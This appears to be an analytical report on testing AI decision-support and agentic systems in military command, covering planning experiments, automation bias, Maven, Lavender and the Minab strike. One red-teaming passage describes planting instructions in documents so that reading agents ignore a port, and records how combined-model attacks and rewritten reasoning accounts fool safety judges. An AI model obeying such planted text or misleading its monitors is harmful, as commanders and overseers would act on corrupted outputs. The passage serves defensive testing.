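In the third experiment, in September 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

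Colonel John Ohlund, whose team ran the experiment, listed its caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress by giving them unfamiliar problems and unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the briefing material for its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Weather entered the simulation only when people manually announced events such as a closed airfield, so the experiment barely tested the kind of mistake Claude had described.

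The 97 per cent is also the winning tool's score, and a winner's score tends to overstate its true validity. If six tools each had a true validity of 85 per cent and graders marked 30 plans from each, the best of the six would score about 93 per cent on average, by luck alone. The winning tool's 49-point lead over the human planners is too large to be luck, but the tool would probably score lower on a second test. A fairer repeat would also give the human planners the cleaned data.

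*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a smaller comparison at the US Army's staff college, in which a team of 14 students and a pair of students who built agents on a Palantir platform analysed the same mission and briefed the results. The larger team took about five hours and the pair took two, or roughly 70 person-hours against four. The pair's briefing achieved "60% equivalence" to the other team's, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. It also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because the pair had left them out of their instructions to the agents.

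Equivalence meant an exact match with the human product, which is a poor measure. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' mission statement was clearer than the students' version, but a score based on matching can't reflect an improvement on the students' work or reveal a mistake that both teams made. The experiment was a single run, and the article describes no blind grading. The agents ran on models of GPT-4.1's generation, which was already about a year old, so the trouble with graphics may not last.

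The vendor Scale AI has a better-sounding result, but outsiders cannot check it. According to a notice for one of its eBooks, reposted in *Media Monitor* (2026), "independent testing" showed that planning teams analysed missions 36 per cent faster, with quality equal to or better than that of control groups. Control groups are the right design, but the notice identifies the tester only as a leading defence research organisation and does not state the number of teams or how quality was judged.

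These comparisons also lack an enemy who reacts. A wargame adds one, but a single game reveals little about a plan because the result also depends on the players and the umpire's rulings. Simulators can play thousands of games, but a plan may win by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. *MA-Bench* notes that the evaluation of COA-GPT, a research system that generates courses of action, used simulated battles and did not check whether the plans followed doctrine. Umpires have long experience of judging plans for problems that have no single right answer, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes borrowing their practices to improve grading by AI.

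### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and chooses its own searches and tools. To prepare strike options, for example, it might search recent reports, look up unit positions, check fuel and munitions, compare routes and write a summary. If the task takes 20 steps and each one succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). For the whole task to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time.

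The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that nobody corrects them and that any one of them makes the chain fail. In practice, agents often notice and correct their own mistakes. If they or their users fix nine errors in ten, the chain succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. But a checker can't catch a mistake it also makes, and a second copy of the same model may accept the same wrong unit position.

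Errors also cluster in hard cases. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten, but gets each step right only 90 per cent of the time on the tenth. It still averages 99 per cent per step, and its overall success rate rises to 91 per cent. But it completes only 12 per cent of the hard tasks, which may be the ones where the commander most needed help.

Finally, a step may do worse inside the chain than in a separate test, because it receives the previous step's output instead of the clean inputs testers supply. If reliability drops to 97 per cent per step, the chain succeeds only 54 per cent of the time. Testers therefore need to run the whole chain as well as its parts. By the earlier arithmetic, 29 complete runs without a failure would show a success rate above 90 per cent on the kinds of task tested.

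### What agents do to existing test methods

Compounding is one of several difficulties that Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and asked what each one assumes about the system. Their framework is the assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. They conclude that the argument is the weakest part for agents, because an agent in use may no longer behave as it did when tested.

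Richard and colleagues find eight testing assumptions that agents weaken. Three of them are that testers can sort a system's behaviour into classes and sample each one, that they know in advance what inputs it will receive, and that its list of connected tools is fixed. An agent composes its own actions, picks its own sources and may gain new tools after approval. They imagine an agent that proposes two moves. One shifts a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other takes away the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignment" and samples only one may never see the dangerous case.

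Testers make three more assumptions, which are that repeated trials sample the same process, that results remain valid until someone changes the software, and that the system's objective stays the same. But an agent with a memory can change without a software update. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of its surroundings. It passes its own inferences to the next watch along with real observations, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. The configuration record still shows the same version, so nothing triggers a retest.

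The seventh assumption is that parts tested separately will work together. Agents that plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance might each produce a sound plan but use different locations for the same friendly units. The last assumption is that a human operator understands the system well enough, and has enough time, to intervene.

Richard and colleagues then look for narrower claims that testers could still support. They set the human operator aside and derive ten claims from the other seven assumptions.

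| Claim | Main methods | What limits confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared range of conditions, as for self-driving cars | An enemy makes the range much harder to declare than road and weather types |
| Testers can recognise a bad process behind a good-looking answer | Step-by-step review of the agent's log; model judges | Labelling is costly, and no judge did well on every type of task in the first expert-labelled comparison |
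| Software blocks forbidden actions | Rules checked before each action | Rules can't capture a broad goal such as the commander's intent |
| Testers can tell real change from random variation | Repeated runs with everything held fixed; monitoring in use | A good average can hide local instability |
| Testers can trace a change to its cause | Logs, replays, altered memory | Logs show what the agent used, not which item changed its behaviour |
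| Corrections reach every copy of a wrong fact in time | Rollback; tracing of dependent records | Damage builds up before all copies change |
| The assembled system performs as its parts predict | Same scenarios with different arrangements of agents; red teaming | Coverage is limited to the scenarios, and no common protocol exists |
| Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Agents write them in ordinary language, with no fixed specification |
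| Testers can follow an error through the system | Planted faults | Automatic checks miss a well-formed message that is wrong |
| Testers can detect behaviour that arises only in combination | Measures of behavioural change | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The rule checker provides the strongest assurance because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. A rule that no tasking order leaves the system without a named officer's approval is precise enough to test thoroughly. Claims about groups of agents have the weakest support. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

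Red teams provide some of the missing evidence if they attack the assembled system. An enemy could plant a sentence in a public document telling any agent that reads it to ignore a certain port, and the agent might obey. Testers can hide such instructions in a share of the test documents and count how often they work. Testing each model alone isn't enough. In one experiment, attackers got unsafe output from either of two models less than 3 per cent of the time, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. Models used to judge agents are also vulnerable. Rewriting an agent's account of its reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

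Richard and colleagues propose managing the remaining uncertainty by having test evidence lapse after certain events, such as a new model, an extra agent or a measured change in behaviour. A named authority would then decide what happens next. Some testing would continue in the field. For instance, the operator could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in use. A plan agreed in advance, of the kind that US regulators accept for medical devices, could allow limited updates without full reapproval.

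### How well the argument stands up

Richard and colleagues did not test any agent, so their analysis rests on inference. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They found the dozen experts they interviewed through personal contacts. Most of the experiments they cite come from civilian settings, and many of the proposed methods exist only in preprints.

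Human staffs would also violate most of the eight assumptions. Officers remember, reinterpret orders and give different answers on different days, and no army has a full specification of how an officer will behave. Armies cope by putting staffs through exercises and repeating the exercises when people leave. The paper's expiry rule is similar, which suggests that the remedy is practical. Agents differ in one important way, because a vendor's update can affect every headquarters that uses the model on the same day, while an officer's departure affects only one staff.

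A buyer can also restore some of the assumptions by giving up features. It can erase the agent's memory after each watch, fix its list of tools and freeze the model. Richard and colleagues object that freezing the naval agent's memory would compromise the capability the buyer wanted. Testers can measure that loss by running the same scenarios with and without the memory. If the loss is small, the commander is better off with the restricted version, because its test results stay valid for longer.

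Expiry rules work only if someone enforces them. According to the paper, the choice of thresholds is a main unresolved problem. A headquarters at war is also unlikely to switch off its planning agent because a certificate has lapsed. It would be more likely to comply if the rule included a fallback, such as returning to the previous version or limiting the agent to simpler tasks.

### Agent Network

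The Pentagon launched Agent Network, the first programme that Richard and colleagues mention, on 25 June 2026. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The CDAO leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. In the release, the department names Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company that builds software for coordinating agents. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but does not identify a tester, a measure or a date.

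The department does not appear to have published a test plan or results since. Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" that were due to hold first demonstrations in July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. When the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November, the Pentagon said existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The results may be classified, or testing may not have got far.

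It is also unclear who would do the testing. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June made assurance one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum did not assign this work to an office or direct any money to it, while repeating the demand to deploy new models within about a month.

Elsewhere in the department, the Pentagon's general AI portal had deployed more than 60,000 agents, Stanley testified in May. Running each one through 29 scenarios would produce more than 1.74 million outputs to grade, so testers will have to concentrate on the agents that can do the most harm. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and said governing all of them would be nearly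 impossible.

According to the release, Agent Network's main safeguard is that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Richard and colleagues left this assumption out of their ten claims because testing it requires experiments with people. Testing the software alone can't show whether a commander will have the time and information to reject a bad option that the software produced in seconds.

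## Testing the operator and the software together

Decision-support software helps a person decide, so testers have to measure the operator and the software together. A detection model's accuracy alone does not determine the system's value, because a careful analyst can get good results from a mediocre model by discarding its mistakes, and a hurried one can approve the mistakes of an excellent model.

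The missile-launcher example shows how much the analyst affects the results. The software raised 590 alerts, 95 of them correct. At 20 seconds per alert, an analyst needs about 3.3 hours to review them all. If the analyst passes 90 per cent of the real launchers and 10 per cent of the false alerts, about 86 launchers and 50 false alerts get through. Precision rises from 16 to 63 per cent, but more than a third of the approved targets are still wrong, and the analyst has rejected nine or ten real launchers.

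If the software raises *H* correct alerts and *F* false ones, and the analyst passes a share *a* of the correct alerts and *b* of the false ones, then

precision after review = *aH* ÷ (*aH* + *bF*).

To reach 95 per cent precision without missing any more launchers, the analyst would have to let through fewer than one in a hundred false alerts. More time would help, but at two minutes per alert the review would take nearly 20 hours, and by then the launchers would probably have moved.

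The vendor could instead cut the false alerts by 90 per cent, to about 50. If the analyst works as before, precision after review reaches about 94 per cent. But two in three alerts would now be real, and an analyst who gets used to that may look less carefully. If the analyst starts passing half of the false alerts, precision is only about 77 per cent. A pass rate measured with one version of the software is therefore weak evidence of the pass rate with the next, even with the same analyst.

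### Same cases, same time limit

Testers should give similar staffs the same cases and time limit, with and without the tool, and also score the software's recommendations with nobody reviewing them. The invented results below assume a two-hour test with 100 proposed targets, 70 of them valid.

| | Targets decided | Valid targets approved | Invalid targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
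|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool | 60 | 38 | 3 | 7% |
| Software alone | 100 | 66 | 12 | 15% |
| Staff with the tool | 100 | 65 | 9 | 12% |

A seller could truthfully say that the tool lets a staff handle two-thirds more targets, but it also triples the number of invalid targets they approve. A commander has to judge whether 27 more valid targets are worth six more invalid ones, and the answer depends on whether the invalid ones are empty sheds or occupied houses. The middle row shows that human review removes only three of the software's 12 wrong approvals, which should worry a buyer who was counting on that review as the main safeguard.

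In a test that compares officers' performance with and without the tool, each officer should see each case only once, because officers will remember a case they have already seen. One group should use the tool for half of the cases and work without it for the other half, while a second group does the reverse. This cancels out differences between the cases. Officers working without the tool should have the maps and databases they normally use, because almost any software will outperform printouts. All the officers should have had only the training that ordinary users get.

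Decisions by the same officer resemble each other, as video frames of the same truck do. The formula used for those frames shows that 1,000 decisions, 50 from each of 20 officers, provide as much information as about 170 independent decisions if the correlation is 0.1. Recruiting more officers adds more information than giving each officer more cases, although officers are harder to get.

Automation bias is hard to measure when the software is accurate. If 98 per cent of its recommendations are right, 100 cases will include about two wrong ones, too few to show whether the staff catch them. Testers can plant extra mistakes, but if they plant too many, the officers will notice and check everything. Giving many officers a few planted mistakes each works better. To distinguish a staff that accepts 10 per cent of wrong recommendations from one that accepts 20 per cent, testers need roughly 200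 wrong recommendations for each staff, or 40 officers with five each.

Some of the planted mistakes should be alerts that the software fails to raise. Researchers call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because no alert came an error of omission.

### Experiments on automation bias

Operators can trust software too little or too much, and both mistakes have killed people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents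 to both machine errors and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In each round they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

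People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. The differences are modest, but they matter for a system like Maven, which gained tens of thousands of users within months. A test that uses only the enthusiasts who helped to develop the software will probably miss the people most inclined to trust it.

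Switching is sometimes correct, since about half of the advice was right. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the paper's statistical model gives about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for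 the survey group.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77 per cent correct in practice and the public 52 per cent, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, who received a tiny amount of course credit.

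The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same rate as the public. That figure looks too high because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer after the AI agreed with it would apparently count as having rejected the advice. The paper counts 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected for all trials with AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

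The most useful result for a buyer is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, because trained officers should give more weight to tested software. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An unverified accuracy claim can therefore cause harm after the sale by persuading operators to check less.

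Rates of 8 or 18 per cent probably understate the problem for operators of a system like Maven. The participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst looking at Maven's video sees the yellow box first. The software in the experiment was also wrong half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more such errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. The experiment could measure only errors of commission, because participants could not revise an answer without first getting advice.

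Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. Their participants were students who worked alone on drawings of aircraft, without fatigue, a superior officer waiting or any consequences. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. A programme office could run one on its own software in a few days, because the method needs only cases with known answers and a way to alter the software's recommendations.

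Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective measures against automation bias make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. An interface could encourage this by asking the analyst to record a judgement before it shows the software's. This step takes time, which the customer bought the software to save, so testers should measure its effect on both automation bias and speed.

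### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors developed Maven, reports the corps's comparison of its 20-person targeting cell with the 2003 cell. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, officials of the Pentagon office that ran Maven, and contractors, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. The study does not name its interviewees, to protect their privacy.

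Probasco studied how the Army managed to build Maven, and says that the details of its use are not suitable for publication. She covers the comparison in two sentences of background, without defining the "performance" that the corps matched or identifying who made the comparison. Performance might mean targets per day, minutes per target or the share of correct decisions. Most of the people Probasco interviewed had helped build or fund Maven.

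The two numbers also seem to count different things. The 20 people were "in" the corps's targeting cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, which seems to mean everyone who supported it. The count of 20 leaves out the corps's outside help, including the staff of the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. The saving may still be very large, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

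The claim has also changed as others repeated it. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco as saying that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting "by a factor of 100". Probasco compared staff numbers, 2,000 against 20, which is also a factor of 100, so a ratio of people appears to have become a ratio of time.

The corps could have produced better evidence from its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Because the organisers of a live-fire exercise know where the practice targets are, they could have counted the ones the cell missed and the wrong targets it approved, then run a second cell through the same exercise without Maven. If they did, the results are not public. The exercises did show that users can catch failures. Soldiers noticed that a detection algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers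 to improve it. But these soldiers had been shaping the software in 90-day cycles and knew it far better than a new user would.

Speed claims are easier to examine when converted into time per decision. Palantir's Sankar claims that one person can plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, which leaves about 14 seconds per strike. By his figures, the old method took about four hours of staff time per strike. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

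Much of the saving is probably real, because much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and 97 per cent collecting the data. If software did all the collecting, the job would go about 33 times faster, but Sankar's claim amounts to a thousandfold speedup. On Cukor's rough percentages, the 4,000 hours of the old method included about 120 hours of analysis, which now have to fit into four hours. Timing the job can't show whether the software does nearly all of that analysis or whether it is no longer done.

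Comparisons of Maven with earlier operations also use different baselines. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Both comparisons may be accurate, but neither isolates the software's effect, because the number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets planners had prepared before the war.

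### Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza raised the question of human review before Maven's use in Iran did. Kahn and colleagues write that Israeli forces used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Researchers don't seriously dispute this, although the details of both systems are secret.

Lavender became famous for the allegation that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike, which would make their approval close to a formality. Kahn and colleagues think this initial reporting was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected its rules of engagement, meaning the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. They say this in a footnote that relies on a single Washington Post investigation from December 2024, so it casts doubt on the allegation but does not refute it. There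 appears to be no published test of how often Lavender's recommendations were wrong or how long officers spent on them.

The two accounts blame different people and would call for different tests. If officers approved names without reading the files, testers could catch them by planting mistakes. If officers read every file and correctly applied a rule that accepted weak evidence, they could pass that test while approving many wrong targets. To detect this, testers would have to run the trial with the real alert threshold and approval rules, and report how many invalid targets those rules let through. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that senior officers can write operating procedures that tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, in which case those senior officers are at fault.

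### Maven in the Iran war

Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets in Iran. The Pentagon has not published how many of the campaign's 13,000 strikes over 38 days hit the wrong target.

The strike on the school in Minab is the most serious known error. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Early reports gave higher numbers. The United States opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found it at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). By June, the US government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

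No official finding on Maven's role in the strike is public. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the results were still unpublished on 23 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Outsiders therefore know about the software's part only from unnamed officials.

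*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September, which is the fullest account of the strike. The article appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline overstates the role of AI. Officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. American databases had listed the site as military for years, although a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main intelligence database. The Decoder also describes the missed note, citing a Los Angeles Times report.

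Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes writes that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target, which would give it a more direct role in the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* emphasises human error instead, citing its own unnamed sources.

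These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. If staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, the error was theirs, but it came from what they believed about the software. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not rule out automation bias, which by definition affects human decision-makers.

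If the reports are accurate, Minab was an error of omission. The software raised no warning, and some staff may have taken that as a sign that the record was sound. The aircraft experiments could not measure this kind of error, but programme offices can look for it with little effort. Before a trial, testers can ask the operators to list what the software checks for them and compare the answers with the vendor's list. Palantir's list evidently did not include outdated records, but some users assumed it did.

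According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody with that job reviewed the site. More staff might have caught the error with the same software. A reported manpower saving can include people whose work nobody took over. A test of operators and software should use the staff numbers the command will actually have in a war.

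American forces made deadly targeting errors before they relied on Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Finding out whether Maven raised or lowered the error rate would require the number of wrong strikes per thousand, counted the same way before and after Maven was adopted. A single disaster can't show this. Even a lower rate would not guarantee fewer victims. If software halved the rate of wrong strikes but helped a command strike ten times as many targets, there would be five times as many wrong strikes.

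After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Erfan reports that Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people missed. This is a sensible response, but it introduces a new vendor claim that needs testing with real operators.

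Testers could take target files with known answers, plant outdated records in some, and count how many of those records the staff catch with and without the software's new function. Suppose staff alone catch 80 per cent of the outdated records and the software alone catches 70 per cent. If each performs as well as before and their misses are independent, together they will catch 94 per cent. But staff who know that the software is checking may check less themselves. If they catch only 20 per cent, the combination catches 76 per cent, less than the staff caught alone.

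## Independent operational testing and the ways programmes avoid it

An operational test is usually the first time that testers from outside the programme office try the whole system, with its operators, data feeds and networks, while an enemy interferes. Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven to catch outdated intelligence. It might work in a trial with ten analysts at their desks and still fail in a headquarters that loses its network twice a night. The Pentagon has detailed rules for operational tests of AI, but most decision-support software can reach its users without such a test.

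### From test plan to verdict

Federal law requires an independent operational test only for major programmes. DOT&E can supervise the testing of other programmes by adding them to its oversight list. A listed programme needs a test and evaluation master plan, or a shorter strategy, that sets out the tests, the resources they need and the decisions they will inform. DOT&E wrote the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), which sets the rules for these documents, and it approves the parts on operational testing.

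The service's operational test agency then plans the event, choosing the unit, the length of the test, the opponent and the measures. Before the test starts, a readiness review confirms that the operators have been trained and that the testers have the software version that users will get. The unit then carries out missions while another unit plays the enemy.

Suppose a brigade's targeting cell uses detection and planning software for five days against an opponent who moves 40 launchers around a training area. Testers know where every launcher is, so they can follow each one through the cell's work. These results are invented:

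| Stage | Launchers remaining | Share of the original 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises a correct alert | 36 | 90% |
| Analyst accepts the alert | 32 | 80% |
| Alert reaches the planners despite jamming | 26 | 65% |
| Strike order is ready before the launcher moves | 21 | 53% |

Although the seller's recall figure of 90 per cent is correct, the brigade has time to strike only about half of the launchers. With only 40 launchers in the test, the true share could plausibly be between 38 and 67 per cent. Operational tests are expensive and therefore small, which makes it all the more important to have the cell do the same work without the software on other days. The software is a great help if the cell manages only 8 of 40 launchers without it, but adds little if the cell manages 20.

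Testers call a system *operationally effective* if typical troops can accomplish their mission with it under the conditions they expect in combat, including enemy action. It is *operationally suitable* if a unit can keep it in use, which depends on reliability, maintenance, training, staffing, safety and how well it works with other equipment. Testers usually also judge whether it is *survivable*, which for software mostly means whether it withstands cyber attack.

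A system can be effective but unsuitable. If the software runs for an average of 20 hours between crashes and takes five hours to restore, it is available 80 per cent of the time. One launcher in five will appear while the software is down, however good the model is.

Reliability is hard to establish in a short test. If crashes occur at random with an average of *M* hours between them, then

chance of no crash in *t* hours = e^(−*t*/*M*).

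To claim an average of at least 100 hours between crashes with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 300 hours without a crash. A five-day exercise that runs around the clock lasts 120 hours, so even with no crashes it supports a claim of only about 40 hours. Testers therefore like to use data from earlier tests as well, including the contractor's own.

The agency reports its findings, and for a major programme DOT&E adds its own analysis. DOT&E also summarises the year's tests in an annual report. It cannot stop a system itself, according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ, so its influence depends on these reports.

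### What the Pentagon's manual asks of AI

DOT&E's manual on AI, DoDM 5000.101, took effect on 9 December 2024. Its full title begins like that of several related manuals: the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). It covers AI-enabled systems on every acquisition route, so a programme on the software pathway has to follow it too. Much of it matches good practice for a detection test, starting with the data:

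| Data set | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Tune the model during development | Yes |
| Test | Check the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Judge performance in operations | No |

The independent set may not share any item with the other three, though this rule does not exclude near-duplicates, such as two frames from the same video. The set must represent real operations, contain kinds of examples that the training data lacked, and allow for erroneous inputs. For a launcher detector trained in the desert, that could mean images of snow and forest and a few corrupted image files.

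Testers must also judge the operator and the software together. They have to find out whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and how much work it can handle. The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and set criteria for retesting the system after fielding. Testers should also advise on the contract, so that the government obtains the models and data sets it needs to check the developer's results. The disaster agency FEMA missed this step when it bought a planning tool without the right to require tests.

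The manual sets no minimum score or number of targets. That is defensible, since a minimum for launchers would make no sense for supply forecasts, but it leaves a lot to the test team. One team could test with 20 launchers and another with 300, and both could correctly report full compliance.

A larger gap is that the manual excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. The manual therefore covers Maven's detection models, which testers already know how to score, but not the agents in Agent Network or the language models that answer Maven users' questions and propose courses of action. The output of these excluded systems is the hardest to judge.

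Enforcement also depends on the oversight list. DOT&E must approve any exception to the manual for a listed programme. For other programmes, the heads of the services and agencies, who also want the software, are responsible for following the manual.

### Maven and the oversight list

Maven does not appear to have been on the oversight list in February 2026, and it has no chapter among the department-wide or Army programmes in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March. The report does cover older command software, with chapters on the Global Command and Control System, which joint headquarters have used for decades, and the Army's Command Post Computing Environment. Maven, which Central Command used to plan strikes on Iran, has had less independent scrutiny on the public record than the systems it is partly replacing.

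That may have changed. Feinberg ordered Maven's conversion into a programme of record in the same month, and DOT&E's *Publications* page shows that a public version of the list followed, dated 14 May 2026. The page for DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) now links to a 2 July version that requires a military access card to open. DOT&E also oversees some classified programmes, which a public list might leave out.

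The annual report contains little about testing AI. Carroll Quade, who was performing the duties of director, writes in the introduction that operators' workload, fatigue and frustration matter more as AI spreads, and that surveys are often the only way to measure them. Surveys are a sensible way to measure frustration but a poor way to detect automation bias, because people who trust software too much do not know it. Quade also wants vendors to build diagnostics into their software so that faults show up early.

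DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the report's chapter on what testers lack, calls for ranges, aerial targets, jammers and simulators. It also lists expertise in data analysis and software integration as necessary for measuring the performance of AI-enabled systems. It doesn't call for labelled images or planning scenarios that vendors have never seen, although the manual's independent test set depends on someone collecting them.

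Quade's introduction supports faster fielding and promises to use data from the whole life of a programme, including the contractor's tests. This saves time, and the reliability arithmetic shows why testers need the extra data. But combining the results can mislead. If a contractor reports 873 detections out of 900 launchers, mostly in the open, and the operational test finds 60 out of 100 under realistic conditions, the combined recall is 93 per cent, although it was 97 per cent in the contractor's tests and 60 per cent in the operational test. The contractor's data can support a claim about open ground, provided that testers have checked the labels, but not about other conditions.

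### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions not required by law and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, is the main evidence of the order's effects. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

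The figure of 30 is already out of date. An appendix to GAO's report breaks down the posts at three dates, and the office had recovered some of them by January 2026:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air, naval, land and space warfare | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

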